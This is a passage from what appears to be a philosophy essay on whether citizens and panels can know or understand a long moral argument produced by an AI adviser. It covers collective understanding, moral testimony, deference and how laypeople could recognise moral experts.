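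Boyd's repair shops also suggest that group understanding and good checking can conflict. A customer who cared only about whether her brakes were safe might prefer the shop where suspicious mechanics redo each other's work. A panel checking an AI system's argument has the same reason to want suspicious members. But mutual reliance may not require trust. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, describes four pupils who have to perform a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*. They barely know each other and assume nothing about how well the others will do. Each learns a part because the scene needs all four, and the performance succeeds. If this counts as mutual reliance, as DuVall argues, then panellists could depend on each other's work and still check it.

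### When "the country understands" is shorthand

While Boyd looks at how the members of a group are related, Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, starts from what the group can do. On this account, understanding something means having enough of the abilities appropriate to it. Anyone can memorise the answer to one question, so the abilities have to cover a wide range, including saying what would have happened if things had been different.

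This seems to help the country. If a foreign government sent it a long exam on the policy, the five panellists could write the answers and the country would get full marks. But Delarivière also asks whose abilities the exam would reveal, and compares three groups that might sit one:

- In the Composite Class, people picked at random each add their own answers. The script is a jumble, and nobody could predict it by treating the class as a single thinker.
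- In the Summative Class, the script contains whatever most members agree on. It is coherent, but anyone who knows what the members think can predict it, so "the class believes this" is only a short way of saying that most of them do.
- On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet as a whole fills in the exam. The inhabitants' own opinions explain nothing about the answers. To make sense of them, one has to treat the planet as the thinker.

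The more complicated the way a group's answers depend on its members' thoughts, the stronger the case for saying that the group itself understands. In the simplest arrangement, a single member decides what the group says. A country that has five panellists take its exam is very close to that. "The country understands" would be true as a figure of speech, just as "France won the match" is true when eleven footballers won it.

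DuVall argues that a language model cannot contribute to a group's understanding on either of Boyd's accounts, partly because models do not understand anything. DuVall compares them to Max Planck's chauffeur, who, in an old story, had heard the physicist's lecture so often that he could deliver it perfectly but could not answer a new question. This comparison no longer fits the mathematics of 2026, since a model could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed.

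DuVall's other argument is that mutual reliance requires a member to recognise that she depends on the others, which DuVall thinks a language model cannot do because it has no sense of self. A functionalist, who thinks that what matters about a mental state is its function, could reply that models already keep track of what they do not know and cannot do. DuVall answers that the dependence must also matter to the member, so that she would feel a failure. This condition is more demanding than Boyd's definition, and it is hard to reconcile with the case of the pupils, who do little more than meet the requirements of the assignment.

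For the country, though, it makes little difference whether the adviser could be a full member of the group. Suppose it could. If it can construct the argument and find the mistakes in it without help, then it is like the bodybuilder, and the panellists are like the friends holding the rope. They would contribute to the group's understanding only if they supplied something the adviser lacked.

### What a society can know without understanding it

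Knowledge may be easier for a society to have than understanding. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that a society can know what few or even none of its members know. Povich defends this view in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* and sets out conditions for such knowledge. The claim must be true and accessible to the members who need it. The society must also regularly produce claims, have some mechanism that tends to filter out false ones, and use the results in its actions or further inquiries. Science fits these conditions well, because journals publish claims, reviewers and experiments weed out many of them, and engineers build things with the rest.

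Two of Bird's cases show how little collective knowledge depends on what any individual knows. Dr Q makes a discovery and dies without telling anyone, so she knew it but science did not. Dr N publishes a discovery in a reputable journal and dies, after which everyone forgets about it. Bird says science still knows it, because scientists could look it up.

Suppose that sixty years later, all 200 people who could follow the adviser's argument are dead, but the argument and the panel's report are in the national library. On Bird's view, the country may still know that the policy is right. Jennifer Lackey, his main critic, would say that the country is only in a position to know, like someone who has not yet opened a letter in which a friend confesses to a crime.

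Koscholke (2020) replies in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know* that people know many things they have never thought about. For example, a woman who knows that today is Thursday also knows that it is either Thursday or raining in Lima. That is true, but she could work it out instantly. An argument that takes two years to learn seems much more like the sealed letter.

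The country has a better claim to know while the panellists are alive. Lackey's account requires a significant share of the members responsible for a group's view to have justified beliefs. In a company, those members might be the board. Five people's beliefs may be enough if the panel is responsible for the country's view, but if the voters are responsible, many of them need to be justified in believing the panel.

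They might also disbelieve it. Lackey imagines most scientists coming to reject what Dr N had shown, and asks how science could still know it. Povich replies that the published result may undermine their belief that it is false, because they could easily have consulted it. Citizens who voted against the policy would have a better excuse, since a two-year argument is not easy to consult.

All of this assumes a mechanism that filters out false claims. Some groups can show that theirs works. After a serious malfunction, the crew of the USS *Palau* brought the ship safely to anchor, which nobody aboard could have done alone. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) uses the case to argue that a crew can know where its ship is even when no sailor does. If the crew's methods had been bad, the ship might have run aground.

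Philosophy has nothing comparable. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, compares philosophers with the physicists who study semiconductors, Bird's favourite example of a community that knows things. The physicists mostly publish in teams of two to twenty and share many laws, methods and units. Philosophers mostly publish alone and disagree about their starting points. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the theory of knowledge, about 38% favoured one of the main views of what justifies a belief and 37% favoured its rival. Only two of the ten questions in their field had an answer with more than 75% support. Pharr concludes that such communities do not yet work together closely enough to know things in Bird's sense. How reliable their filters are is a further question. The 200 might do better than philosophers in general because they would all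 be studying the same argument, but they would bring the same disagreements to it.

It is also hard to call the panel an expert in its own right. Some theories define expertise by how much of the truth about a subject someone has. *What groups can tell us about expertise* (Leitgeb, 2025) argues that current versions of these theories make group experts little more than a conceptual possibility, and proposes a condition that would make them more feasible. Any such theory is even harder to apply in ethics, because there is no answer key.

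People can verify a claim without understanding why it is true. They can accept the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, because they can trust the checking programs for reasons that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Verification does require a filter that somebody can show to be reliable, and for a moral premise the best one available is a person who understands the argument and tests the premise on other cases. The country might therefore know that the policy is right without understanding why, but only if somebody understood the argument when the panel gave its verdict.

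Knowledge of this kind would not adapt well. If the birth rate doubled twenty years later, the country would need to work out whether the old reasons still applied. The verdict in the library would not help unless somebody relearned the argument.

### An argument divided among twenty checkers

Each panellist in the example has followed the whole argument. An adviser could easily produce an argument too long for any one person to follow, and the obvious response would be to divide it among several people. Kallestrup, in *Who Knows?*, describes a physicist and a mathematician who split an argument in this way. The physicist confirms a version of string theory, and the mathematician proves that if this version is correct, parallel universes exist. They never discuss their work, and an assistant who understands neither half combines the results and publishes them. Kallestrup says the team knows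 that parallel universes exist, although none of its members knows this.

He would say this only of a group with assigned roles, common goals and shared intentions, such as a university committee, and not of a collection of people like the inhabitants of Edinburgh. A team of checkers would qualify more easily than the citizens of a country. Other philosophers look for knowledge in individuals even when people work as a group. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, proposes an account on which an individual expert can know what a collaboration has produced, and not merely by testimony.

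Koscholke's password example is closer to a long argument. The founder of a lemonade company tells one employee the first character of a password. She tells the next employee what the second character is if the first is such-and-such, and so on. Nobody knows the last character, but the employees can work it out by pooling what they know. Koscholke argues that together they know the password.

Twenty people who each checked one step of a twenty-step argument would be in a similar position. Each could say only that her step holds if the earlier ones do. Suppose each has a 98% chance of being right about her step, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is then 0.98^20, or about 67%. To raise it to 95%, each checker would need a 99.7% chance of being right.

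Nobody has checked that the steps fit together, either. The password scheme works because "the seventh character" means the same thing to every employee. In a moral argument, the people checking steps 3 and 17 might take "worth living" in different senses, and the argument could then fail even if both were right about their own steps. If each of the 19 joins between neighbouring steps also has a 2% chance of containing a change in meaning like this, the chance that everything is in order falls to 45%. Asking each checker to read her neighbour's step would help, but a term from step 3 may not return until step 17, so catching every change could mean comparing all 190 pairs of steps.

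Mathematicians have faced this problem for decades. A "group" is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. A theorem shows that every finite simple group either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Scientific American in 2015, the proof runs to about 15,000 pages, or by some estimates 10,000, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker (2026), in *Big mathematics*, suggest that the proof may be the first case of mathematics on this scale, and they are studying the role of trust and consensus in it.

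That trust was once misplaced. In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced that the proof was complete. He believed a colleague had finished the case of the "quasithin" groups, but the manuscript had gaps and never appeared. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed the case in 2004, in about 1,200 pages. Readers of individual papers were not well placed to notice the fault, because it lay in how the parts fitted together. By then only a few ageing specialists knew the whole proof well. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon wrote a 350-page overview of it.

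In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a version of the whole proof that a computer could check. Dozens of AI agents, working under its staff, completed the work in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Some errors were to be expected, because if 500 papers each had a 98% chance of containing no mistakes, the chance that all were free of them would be about 1 in 24,000. The theorem survived because a faulty step can often be repaired, especially by someone who sees what it was meant to achieve.

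A computer check also covers how the parts of a proof fit together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* points out that proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, while Lean requires every one. A term that Lean has accepted keeps the same definition wherever it appears, so its meaning cannot change from one paper to the next. Mathematicians no longer need to rely on a few specialists to know that the classification is true, though they may still need them to explain why or to adapt its methods.

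Twenty people checking a moral argument could borrow some of this. They could agree on a formal definition of "worth living" and let a computer enforce it. But they would still lack the most important test in ethics, which is to see where the premises lead together. One checker might reasonably accept the premise about adding people, and another the premise about sharing wellbeing equally, without either of them coming across the 10 billion people at level 1.1. Somebody has to understand the whole argument, at least in outline, to find out that the two of them have jointly agreed to this.

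## What other citizens gain from an intermediary's word

Suppose all five panellists understand the argument, the policy is right, and they say so on the evening news. Ines, a bus driver who has never seen the argument, believes them and votes for the policy.

If she has good reason to trust the panel, she may know that the policy is right, but she could not explain why to her passengers. It is less clear whether the panel could help her explain it, or how much it matters that she can't.

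### Why understanding is harder to pass on than knowledge

Suppose a panellist adds that the policy is right because the extra people would have lives worth living. Ines believes this too, so she now knows why the policy is right and could repeat the reason if asked. Then a passenger asks whether the same reason would justify doubling the family payments and closing some hospitals to fund them. Ines has no idea, because the panellist didn't tell her how much weight to give it against other reasons.

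For Hills, this is the difference between knowing why and understanding why. Understanding is similar to know-how because it consists of abilities, which people mostly acquire by practising. Hearing a good description of swimming, for example, doesn't teach anyone to swim. In later work, Hills distinguishes transmission, in which a pupil accepts what the teacher says and gains second-hand knowledge, from propagation, in which the pupil gains first-hand knowledge. The 200 people took two years to learn the adviser's argument by propagation, while a news announcement can teach other citizens only by transmission.

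Some philosophers reply that understanding why something is so is just a kind of knowledge. Hills thinks the label matters less than whether people can pass understanding on by telling someone. Even philosophers who classify know-how as knowledge accept that it is hard to pass on this way. Ines would still be unable to answer her passenger if understanding were a kind of knowledge.

### Objections to taking moral claims on trust

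Many philosophers think there is something wrong with what Ines did, even if the panel gave her knowledge. Robert Hopkins argues that testimony can make moral knowledge available, but a person has no right to rely on it until she grasps the reasons for herself. Kenneth Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* quotes Hopkins's conclusion that "one should not exploit that resource."

Hills's objection starts from Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third person, who gives correct change because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is not responding to whatever makes it right, so his action is right but lacks moral worth. The same would be true of Ines's vote.

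In *Moral Testimony and its Authority*, Nickel (2001) argues that a morally good action must rest on recognising the moral reasons for it. In one of his examples, which Boyd retells, a friend asks for a loan to pay the rent, but may spend it on drugs. The would-be lender asks his mother, who advises him to wait until the friend has sorted out his life. If the friend asks why he can't have the money, "because my mother told me so" is a poor answer. A teacher whose school lost money under the policy would be just as dissatisfied if Ines told her that the panel had said so.

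Hopkins's and Hills's objections concern Ines's own beliefs and character, while Nickel's example suggests that she may owe other people an explanation. But none of these objections implies that she would be more likely to vote correctly if she relied on her own judgment.

### When a wrong vote would hurt other people

Suppose Ines would be right about questions like this 55% of the time on her own, and the panel is right 80% of the time. If she ignores the panel, the chance that she supports the wrong policy rises from 20% to 45%, and other people will bear most of the consequences. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Deferring to a moral expert is therefore sometimes admirable and even required. It would be odd for Ines to tell the teacher that she had accepted a higher risk of harming the pupils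 so that her vote would have more moral worth.

Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy, and he attributes this to the emotions that accompany moral judgments. People want one another to care about the particular things that make an action right or wrong, such as a child's overcrowded classroom, and not only about rightness in the abstract. Ines can't care about those things if she knows only the verdict. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, doubts this explanation because people often judge a distant disaster to be terrible without feeling much, and nobody thinks they formed that belief improperly.

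Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, goes further and denies that there is any good objection to deferring in the most basic case. He imagines a host whose poor cousin is coming to town. The host wonders whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel, or whether he may offer his floor or a friend's couch. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be reliable about generosity. She says the couch is fine, and he believes her without seeing why. If he cannot understand the matter, his only other options are to guess or do nothing. Neither would give him any understanding, so the value of understanding is no reason to refuse Gina's advice. Ines is in the same position on election day, when she can defer, guess or stay at home.

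She could perhaps have taken two years off to study the argument. Sreenivasan answers this sort of complaint by saying that her mistake was then not studying, and that she would have made the same mistake if she had guessed, so it isn't specific to deference.

This seems right, but Gina's task is easier than the panel's. Sreenivasan himself points out that being reliable about one virtue, such as generosity, is much easier than being reliable about what is right all things considered, which also requires knowing about the other virtues and resolving conflicts between them. The panel's verdict on the policy is an all-things-considered judgment. So Ines has better reason to trust the panel about whether a step in the argument follows than about whether the country should adopt the policy.

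Deferring also does not stop her from understanding the argument later. She did not understand it before she deferred, and it is often easier to see why something is true once one knows that it is. The value of understanding therefore gives her a reason to keep thinking after she accepts the verdict, but not a reason to reject it. McShane's *Moral Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2018) similarly argues that depending on moral testimony is compatible with the ideal of having and using moral understanding.

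Hills accepts some deference too. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but some people would fail if they tried to copy her. Similarly, Hills says some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Much of the dispute is therefore about who should defer and how often.

Fileva worries instead about what happens when deference becomes a general practice. She doubts that missing understanding is the real problem, because people happily rely on moral intuitions they can't explain, such as their different reactions to different trolley problems. In her view, people in Western societies are uneasy about moral deference because they see moral questions as a shared task to which everyone has a duty to contribute. The community is more likely to find the moral truth if it consults everyone's moral compass, whereas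 nobody thinks that asking everyone would help in physics.

In the example, if 9,999,800 people vote as the panel recommends, the result contains no more moral evidence than the panel's report. If the panel overlooked something that any parent would have noticed, the vote will not reveal it.

This is a strong argument against deferring about everything. It suggests that Ines should keep judging the parts she can judge, which she can do only if the panel tells her more than its verdict. It does not show that she should have her own opinion on whether step 140 follows from step 139, since that opinion would be worth very little.

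### How far the panel can share its reasons

The panel could tell citizens what the reasons are, even if citizens cannot see why those reasons are good ones. Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend the value of this in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*. A union member might learn from her colleagues that solidarity is a reason to strike now, without grasping why it outweighs everything else. She would need their help again in the next dispute. But Jones and Schroeter hold that she can strike for the sake of solidarity, not merely because her colleagues told her to. Hills agrees that she can know the reason but denies that she can act for it. She fails to grasp something very close to what Dishaw takes to be the object of moral understanding, the relation of support between a fact and an action.

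Jones and Schroeter think the possibility matters because people have to decide things together. They describe a dean on a committee hiring a philosopher. The philosophers on the committee are convinced that one candidate's work is the best, but the dean cannot see this himself and threatens to block the appointment. He assumes that other people are wrong unless they can convince him. He considers this conscientious, but he has no particular reason to think that he would recognise excellent philosophy. If he trusted his colleagues, he could support the candidate because her work is excellent, although he would know this only second-hand.

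Ines could make the dean's mistake if she voted against every policy whose justification she couldn't follow. But as Jones and Schroeter acknowledge, the committee had agreed in advance that philosophical excellence was the criterion. The country has no such agreement about extra lives. It would be much less reasonable to ask the dean to trust his colleagues about whether the university should care about excellence.

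Boyd is more optimistic, and argues that testimony can sometimes pass on understanding itself. In one example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent animals, and can explain why. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister tells him he shouldn't, because cuttlefish are really smart. He immediately understands why he shouldn't, because her remark fits into reasoning he already has. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the hearer's own earlier thinking plays a significant part in what the hearer gains from it.

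Fileva would say that if Sascha really understands, he no longer believes the claim on his sister's word. Who is right hardly matters for Ines, since she could explain and apply the reason either way. But the example is a favourable one, because Sascha's sister supplies a fact about animals, which nobody minds taking on trust, and he already held the moral principle. Boyd also requires the new claim to be closely related to something the hearer grasps, and thinks Sascha's reasons are probably too remote to help him understand why he should adopt a pet instead of buying one from a breeder. An argument that takes two years to learn must contain much that is remote from anything Ines has thought about. The panel can probably help her understand some parts of it, but not the whole.

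The panellists also depend on other people. Malfatti argues in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* that people rely on one another for understanding in much the same ways as for knowledge, and distinguishes between kinds of reliance. A traveller hears from a stranger that her flight has changed gates, and checks the screen herself. She would not have looked without the stranger, but her knowledge now rests on what she saw. In another case, a theatregoer behind a pillar learns from her neighbour that Othello has just killed Desdemona. She can't check, so her knowledge continues to rest on what the neighbour saw.

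A panellist will depend on others in both ways. A colleague may point out a gap that she then sees for herself, but she will have to accept an economist's forecast of pension costs. Ines differs from the panellist mainly in how much she has to accept without checking, and a good explanation could reduce that.

### An explanation in layers

Suppose that the comparison of populations A, A+ and B is the core of the adviser's argument, and that most of the two years goes on defending its premises. The panel could publish a single page, with the figures for the three populations attached:

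1. **Conclusion.** The country should favour more lives, even if each life is somewhat worse.
2. **First reason.** Adding people whose lives are worth living leaves the world at least as good as before, if nobody else loses by it.
3. **Second reason.** It is better for everyone to be equally well off, with more wellbeing in total, than for half of them to be far behind.
4. **Strongest objection.** If we apply these reasons again and again, they favour 10 billion people whose lives are barely worth living over 10 million whose lives are excellent. We accept this, but many thoughtful people do not.

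Ines could read this in two minutes. It would answer some of her questions, but others would still depend on trust.

| Her question | What she can judge | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the panel support the policy? | She can state both reasons | That the argument really depends on these two |
| Do the reasons lead to the conclusion? | She can follow the steps from A to A+ to B | That the steps have no hidden assumption |
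| Are the reasons true? | She can compare them with her own convictions | That the panel's replies to rival views succeed |
| Does the objection defeat the argument? | She can ask whether she accepts the 10 billion lives | That there is no stronger objection |
| Would the policy still be right if the birth rate doubled? | Very little | Whatever the panel says about it |

She now has something to say to the teacher whose school will lose money. The teacher might object that the first reason applies only if nobody else loses, and she herself is losing. The answer is that the step from A to A+ compares two possible populations and does not describe what the government would do. The loss comes in the second step, where 10 million people fall from level 10 to level 8 while another 10 million rise from level 4 to level 8. The gains total 40 million and the losses 20 million.

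Ines might work this out with the figures in front of her. But other objections will have answers that take months to learn, and for those she can't tell whether the teacher has found a real fault or raised an objection that the panel answered in its first week. She would have to ask the panel and believe its reply.

The panel also chooses which objection to print. If it badly wanted the country to adopt the policy, it could pick one that sounds alarming but is easy to answer, and Ines couldn't tell. It would be safer if the panel's most sceptical member, or an outside critic who has studied the argument, wrote that part.

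The objection can also help Ines decide whether to defer at all. Zhuang (2024), in *Moral testimony: another defense*, argues that a person may reasonably accept someone's moral testimony if she can expect she would make the same or a similar judgment herself. She is then borrowing the result of thinking she could have done. If Ines finds it obvious that 10 billion barely worthwhile lives are worse than 10 million excellent ones, she has some reason to expect she would have disagreed with the panel. Two years of study might have changed her mind, but without the objection she wouldn't know that she and the panel differed.

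### Whether people use the reasons they receive

An explanation like this is much less useful if readers look only at the conclusion. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with UK participants on whether people who change their moral views after advice from a language model are weighing its reasons or deferring to it.

The first experiment had 189 participants, who read six everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each side. Some participants received only selfish advice and others only altruistic advice, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, participants given selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly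 than those given altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after using a model called AdviceAI. It first gave half of them sensible answers to their questions and the other half absurd ones, such as telling a participant whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the sensible advice at 38 and of the absurd advice at −33. Both groups then received the same advice on the dilemma, which appeared to come from AdviceAI. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, and Landes and colleagues found no evidence that the model's earlier performance made any difference.

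People may have ignored the model's record because they were judging its reasons, so the third experiment varied the reasons. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people. One group got the original reasons, a second got only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and a third got ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

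The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the one with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive. The one with ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They add that another team, using a single dilemma about sacrificing people, also found that adding a justification made no difference.

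The evidence for deference is weaker than it sounds. Going by the reported averages, people moved about 10 points when given good reasons and 7 when given none, and an experiment of this size would usually miss a real difference of 3 points. The good reasons were also fairly obvious. Anyone who reads that a laptop could sell for $300 instead of $200 can see the case for taking the money. People given no reasons could therefore supply their own, but citizens could not do that with an argument that takes two years to learn.

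In Venerina and colleagues' conformity experiment, by contrast, adding a sentence or two of justification made an AI voice much more influential. Most of the verdicts in that study went against the prevailing moral view, so perhaps people want a reason mainly when a recommendation surprises them. Neither study tested an argument that its participants would have struggled to follow.

The Kent experiments suggest that the panel could not learn what its explanation had achieved by asking readers whether the reasons had persuaded them. Participants who saw good reasons reported rethinking their answers more than those who saw none, but their answers had not moved significantly further. The panel would learn more by giving readers a new case, such as a country where extra children would leave everyone else much poorer, and seeing whether they could work out what its reasons imply about that case.

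## How citizens could tell which intermediaries to trust

Until now, Ines has heard from only one side. Suppose Marta, one of the five panellists, says on the evening news that the argument is sound, and Oskar, who also spent two years studying it but is not on the panel, says it fails. Ines can't check either claim, and the vote is next week.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a layperson has good reason to believe one expert rather than another. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

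- the arguments each expert gives, and how each answers the other;
- whether other experts agree;
- other people's assessments of the experts' competence, including credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

His examples come mostly from medicine, science and the courts. In ethics, some of this evidence holds up much better than the rest.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence in ethics

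Ines can't follow most steps of the argument, but she could watch Marta and Oskar debate it. If Marta answered every objection and Oskar kept failing to answer hers, Goldman would count this as some sign that Marta knows more, even though Ines couldn't judge any of the answers. He gives less weight to how quick and polished the answers are, because a well-coached witness can answer quickly and smoothly without knowing much.

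By 2026 even the first sign is weak. Marta could have an AI system prepare a reply to everything Oskar might say, and Ines couldn't tell a good reply from one that only sounded plausible. An honest debate would mostly show who knew the argument better, and Oskar might know it less well than Marta but still be right that one of its premises is false.

The number of other experts on each side is also evidence, to the extent that they reached their views independently. Credentials depend on agreement too, though less obviously. Goldman points out that certifiers pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that the certifiers consider fundamental. This is reassuring in medicine, where patients' recoveries give outsiders some reason to trust the certifiers. If a committee of utilitarians certified Marta, Ines would learn that Marta reasons well by utilitarian standards,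 but Ines would still need a reason to trust the committee.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought philosophical training helped people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists of. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that people who understand moral problems better must also be better judges of them, other things being equal. That seems right, but other things may not be equal for someone who has devoted two years to one argument.

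Evidence about interests carries over to ethics best. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use this without knowing any pharmacology. According to Sherman's *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014), even the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who doubts that people can identify moral experts, grants that the abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral views. They didn't need a test of moral accuracy, because financial interests distort people's judgment about so many things that can be checked.

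Ines could therefore ask who paid for Marta's two years of study, and whether the adviser's developer employs her. She should also consider that all 200 have an interest in the argument being sound, because if it is worthless, so is the ability to follow it that they worked hard to gain. Oskar is speaking against that interest, which counts slightly in his favour unless he expects to become famous as the dissenter. Even after Ines sets aside everyone with an obvious stake, several disinterested people may still disagree.

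Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of all, and that laypeople can judge one. Today only an expert can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the prediction was right. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. No future event will show whether it is right to favour more lives or better lives, so Ines has to do without the evidence that would help her most.

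### Recognising better judgment than one's own

The philosopher Michael Cholbi concludes from difficulties like these that moral experts are of no use to anybody. Nguyen sets out Cholbi's argument, known as the credentials problem, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* and then tries to answer it. A moral expert is somebody who very reliably gives correct moral advice. To recognise one, a person has to recognise correct advice, or at least good moral reasons, and that takes moral expertise. So the only people who can recognise a moral expert are those who don't need the advice.

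A later article, *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory. If so, Ines is in an even worse position, because she might have to work out which theory that is before she could find an expert.

Nguyen identifies two features of a subject that create this problem. The first is that people without expertise have no test they can apply to the results. Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car, but most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from gibberish. The second is that the subject has no links to another subject where such a test exists. Nguyen calls a subject with both features a cognitive island. He thinks ethics and the appreciation of art are likely examples, though he doesn't try to prove it.

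He argues that Cholbi's conclusion doesn't follow even on an island, because Cholbi divides people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Hardly anybody is a complete novice in ethics, and experts consult one another constantly.

In one of Nguyen's cases, a teacher has a friend, Samantha, who thinks about moral questions much faster than he does. Whenever he has had time to think a question through, he has ended up agreeing with her, although it can take him a month. When a student plagiarises an essay and claims to have misunderstood the citation rules, the teacher has to decide at once whether to report it. Samantha says to give the student another chance, and he takes her word for it. He has good grounds to, since he would probably have reached the same answer himself with more time.

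This reply shows only that he can find someone as good as himself. If he judges people by whether they agree with him, it seems he could never find anyone better, because he would count each disagreement as the other person's mistake. Nguyen answers with the case of an academic adviser who keeps challenging a student's considered views. After thinking it over, the student usually finds that the adviser's new argument is better than his earlier reasons, and that his old view now looks naive. They end up agreeing, but the better arguments always start with the adviser, which gives the student reason to think the adviser is more expert than he is.

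Ines could judge Marta and Oskar by their work on smaller moral questions. Each could publish short pieces that a reader can think through in an evening, on questions such as whether a hospital should give priority to patients with young children. After twenty of these, Ines might notice that Oskar had usually pointed out something she had missed, and that she had usually come round to his view. To trust him on enormous moral questions, she would have to assume that someone who is good at small ones is also good at those. Nguyen relies on a similar assumption when he argues that a person with poor judgment on a topic can trust a clear-sighted friend about it. The assumption is reasonable for a neighbouring topic, but less so for a two-year argument about populations.

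Like Nguyen's challenging adviser, a skilled manipulator would keep changing the student's mind and making his old views look naive to him. The student is right to trust his adviser if the arguments that persuade him tend to be good, but he can use only his own judgment to decide whether they are. This weakness in the case matters more in a society with persuasive AI systems.

### Why citizens could not agree on a licence

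Ines might find a trustworthy intermediary on her own, but finding one would be much easier for citizens in general if the government could license intermediaries, as it licenses doctors. People who disagree about the policy would all have to accept the licence, or it wouldn't settle anything between them.

McGrath's doubts are about this sort of public recognition. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview with her on their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert say she thinks moral expertise is in principle no more problematic than other kinds, but that identifying it raises special difficulties. Nguyen quotes her as saying that for moral vision "we possess no analogue to an eye exam". An optician can test people's sight with a letter chart because nobody disputes what the letters are, but ethics has no agreed answer key. McGrath adds that the long study of moral questions has not led philosophers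 to agree, so a degree in the subject can't take the exam's place.

Nguyen thinks this problem can't be overcome on any cognitive island whose inhabitants disagree substantially. On an island, people have to use their own moral judgment to assess an expert, so people with different moral views will choose different experts. Citizens who want more children in the country will admire Marta's clear-headedness, and those who want better schools will admire Oskar's. They might agree on who belongs to the 200 but rank them in opposite orders, as libertarians and progressives do with economists. A group of like-minded people can license advisers for its own use, but this doesn't help it settle disagreements with its opponents.

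The country could probably agree on a narrower licence, which would certify only that the holder understands the argument. Two people who disagree about a premise can still agree on whether a third person understands the argument, for example by asking her to explain it in her own words or to say what would follow without step 12. Marta and Oskar could write such an exam together, and both would pass it. Ines could use the licence to find someone qualified to report what the argument assumes and where it leads, but not to decide whom to believe about whether the assumptions are true.

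Dowding defends a similarly limited role. He argues that society should accept advice from agencies on moral issues, but that the agencies' authority should not rest on the idea that some people know better than others what is moral.

### How bad judgment finds bad advisers

When people use their moral judgment to choose advisers, flaws in that judgment affect the choice. Nguyen's examples include racists who turn to more fanatical racists for guidance, and men who admire pick-up artists and learn from them how to lie and manipulate. The new advisers confirm and strengthen the views that led people to choose them. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber.

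A small calculation shows how this can happen to a conscientious person. Suppose two citizens each answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions, compare their answers with those of two advisers, and choose the adviser who agrees with them more often. The good adviser is right on 90 of the questions and the bad one on 20, and everyone's mistakes are independent.

| Citizen's own correct answers | Agreements with the good adviser | Agreements with the bad adviser | Correct answers after deferring to the chosen adviser |
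|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 44 | 90 |
| 40 | 42 | 56 | 20 |

The same sensible procedure takes the first citizen from 60 correct answers to 90 and the second from 40 to 20. More questions would only make the second citizen more certain of having chosen well. Few people are wrong about most moral questions, but whole societies have been wrong about most questions of a certain kind, such as what husbands owed their wives. On those questions, nearly everybody would have been in the second citizen's position.

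Nguyen says that echo chambers on subjects like climate change or medicine usually need something to protect them from ordinary evidence that could break them up, such as leaders who discredit all outside sources or followers who prefer comfort to truth. On a cognitive island, no such evidence exists, so even a careful, honest person can get trapped.

People may not be able to escape the problem by listening to everyone instead of choosing whom to trust. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner that tested something similar. The approach worked in models where more confident people were also more likely to be right. Without that assumption, which Nguyen calls wildly implausible, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

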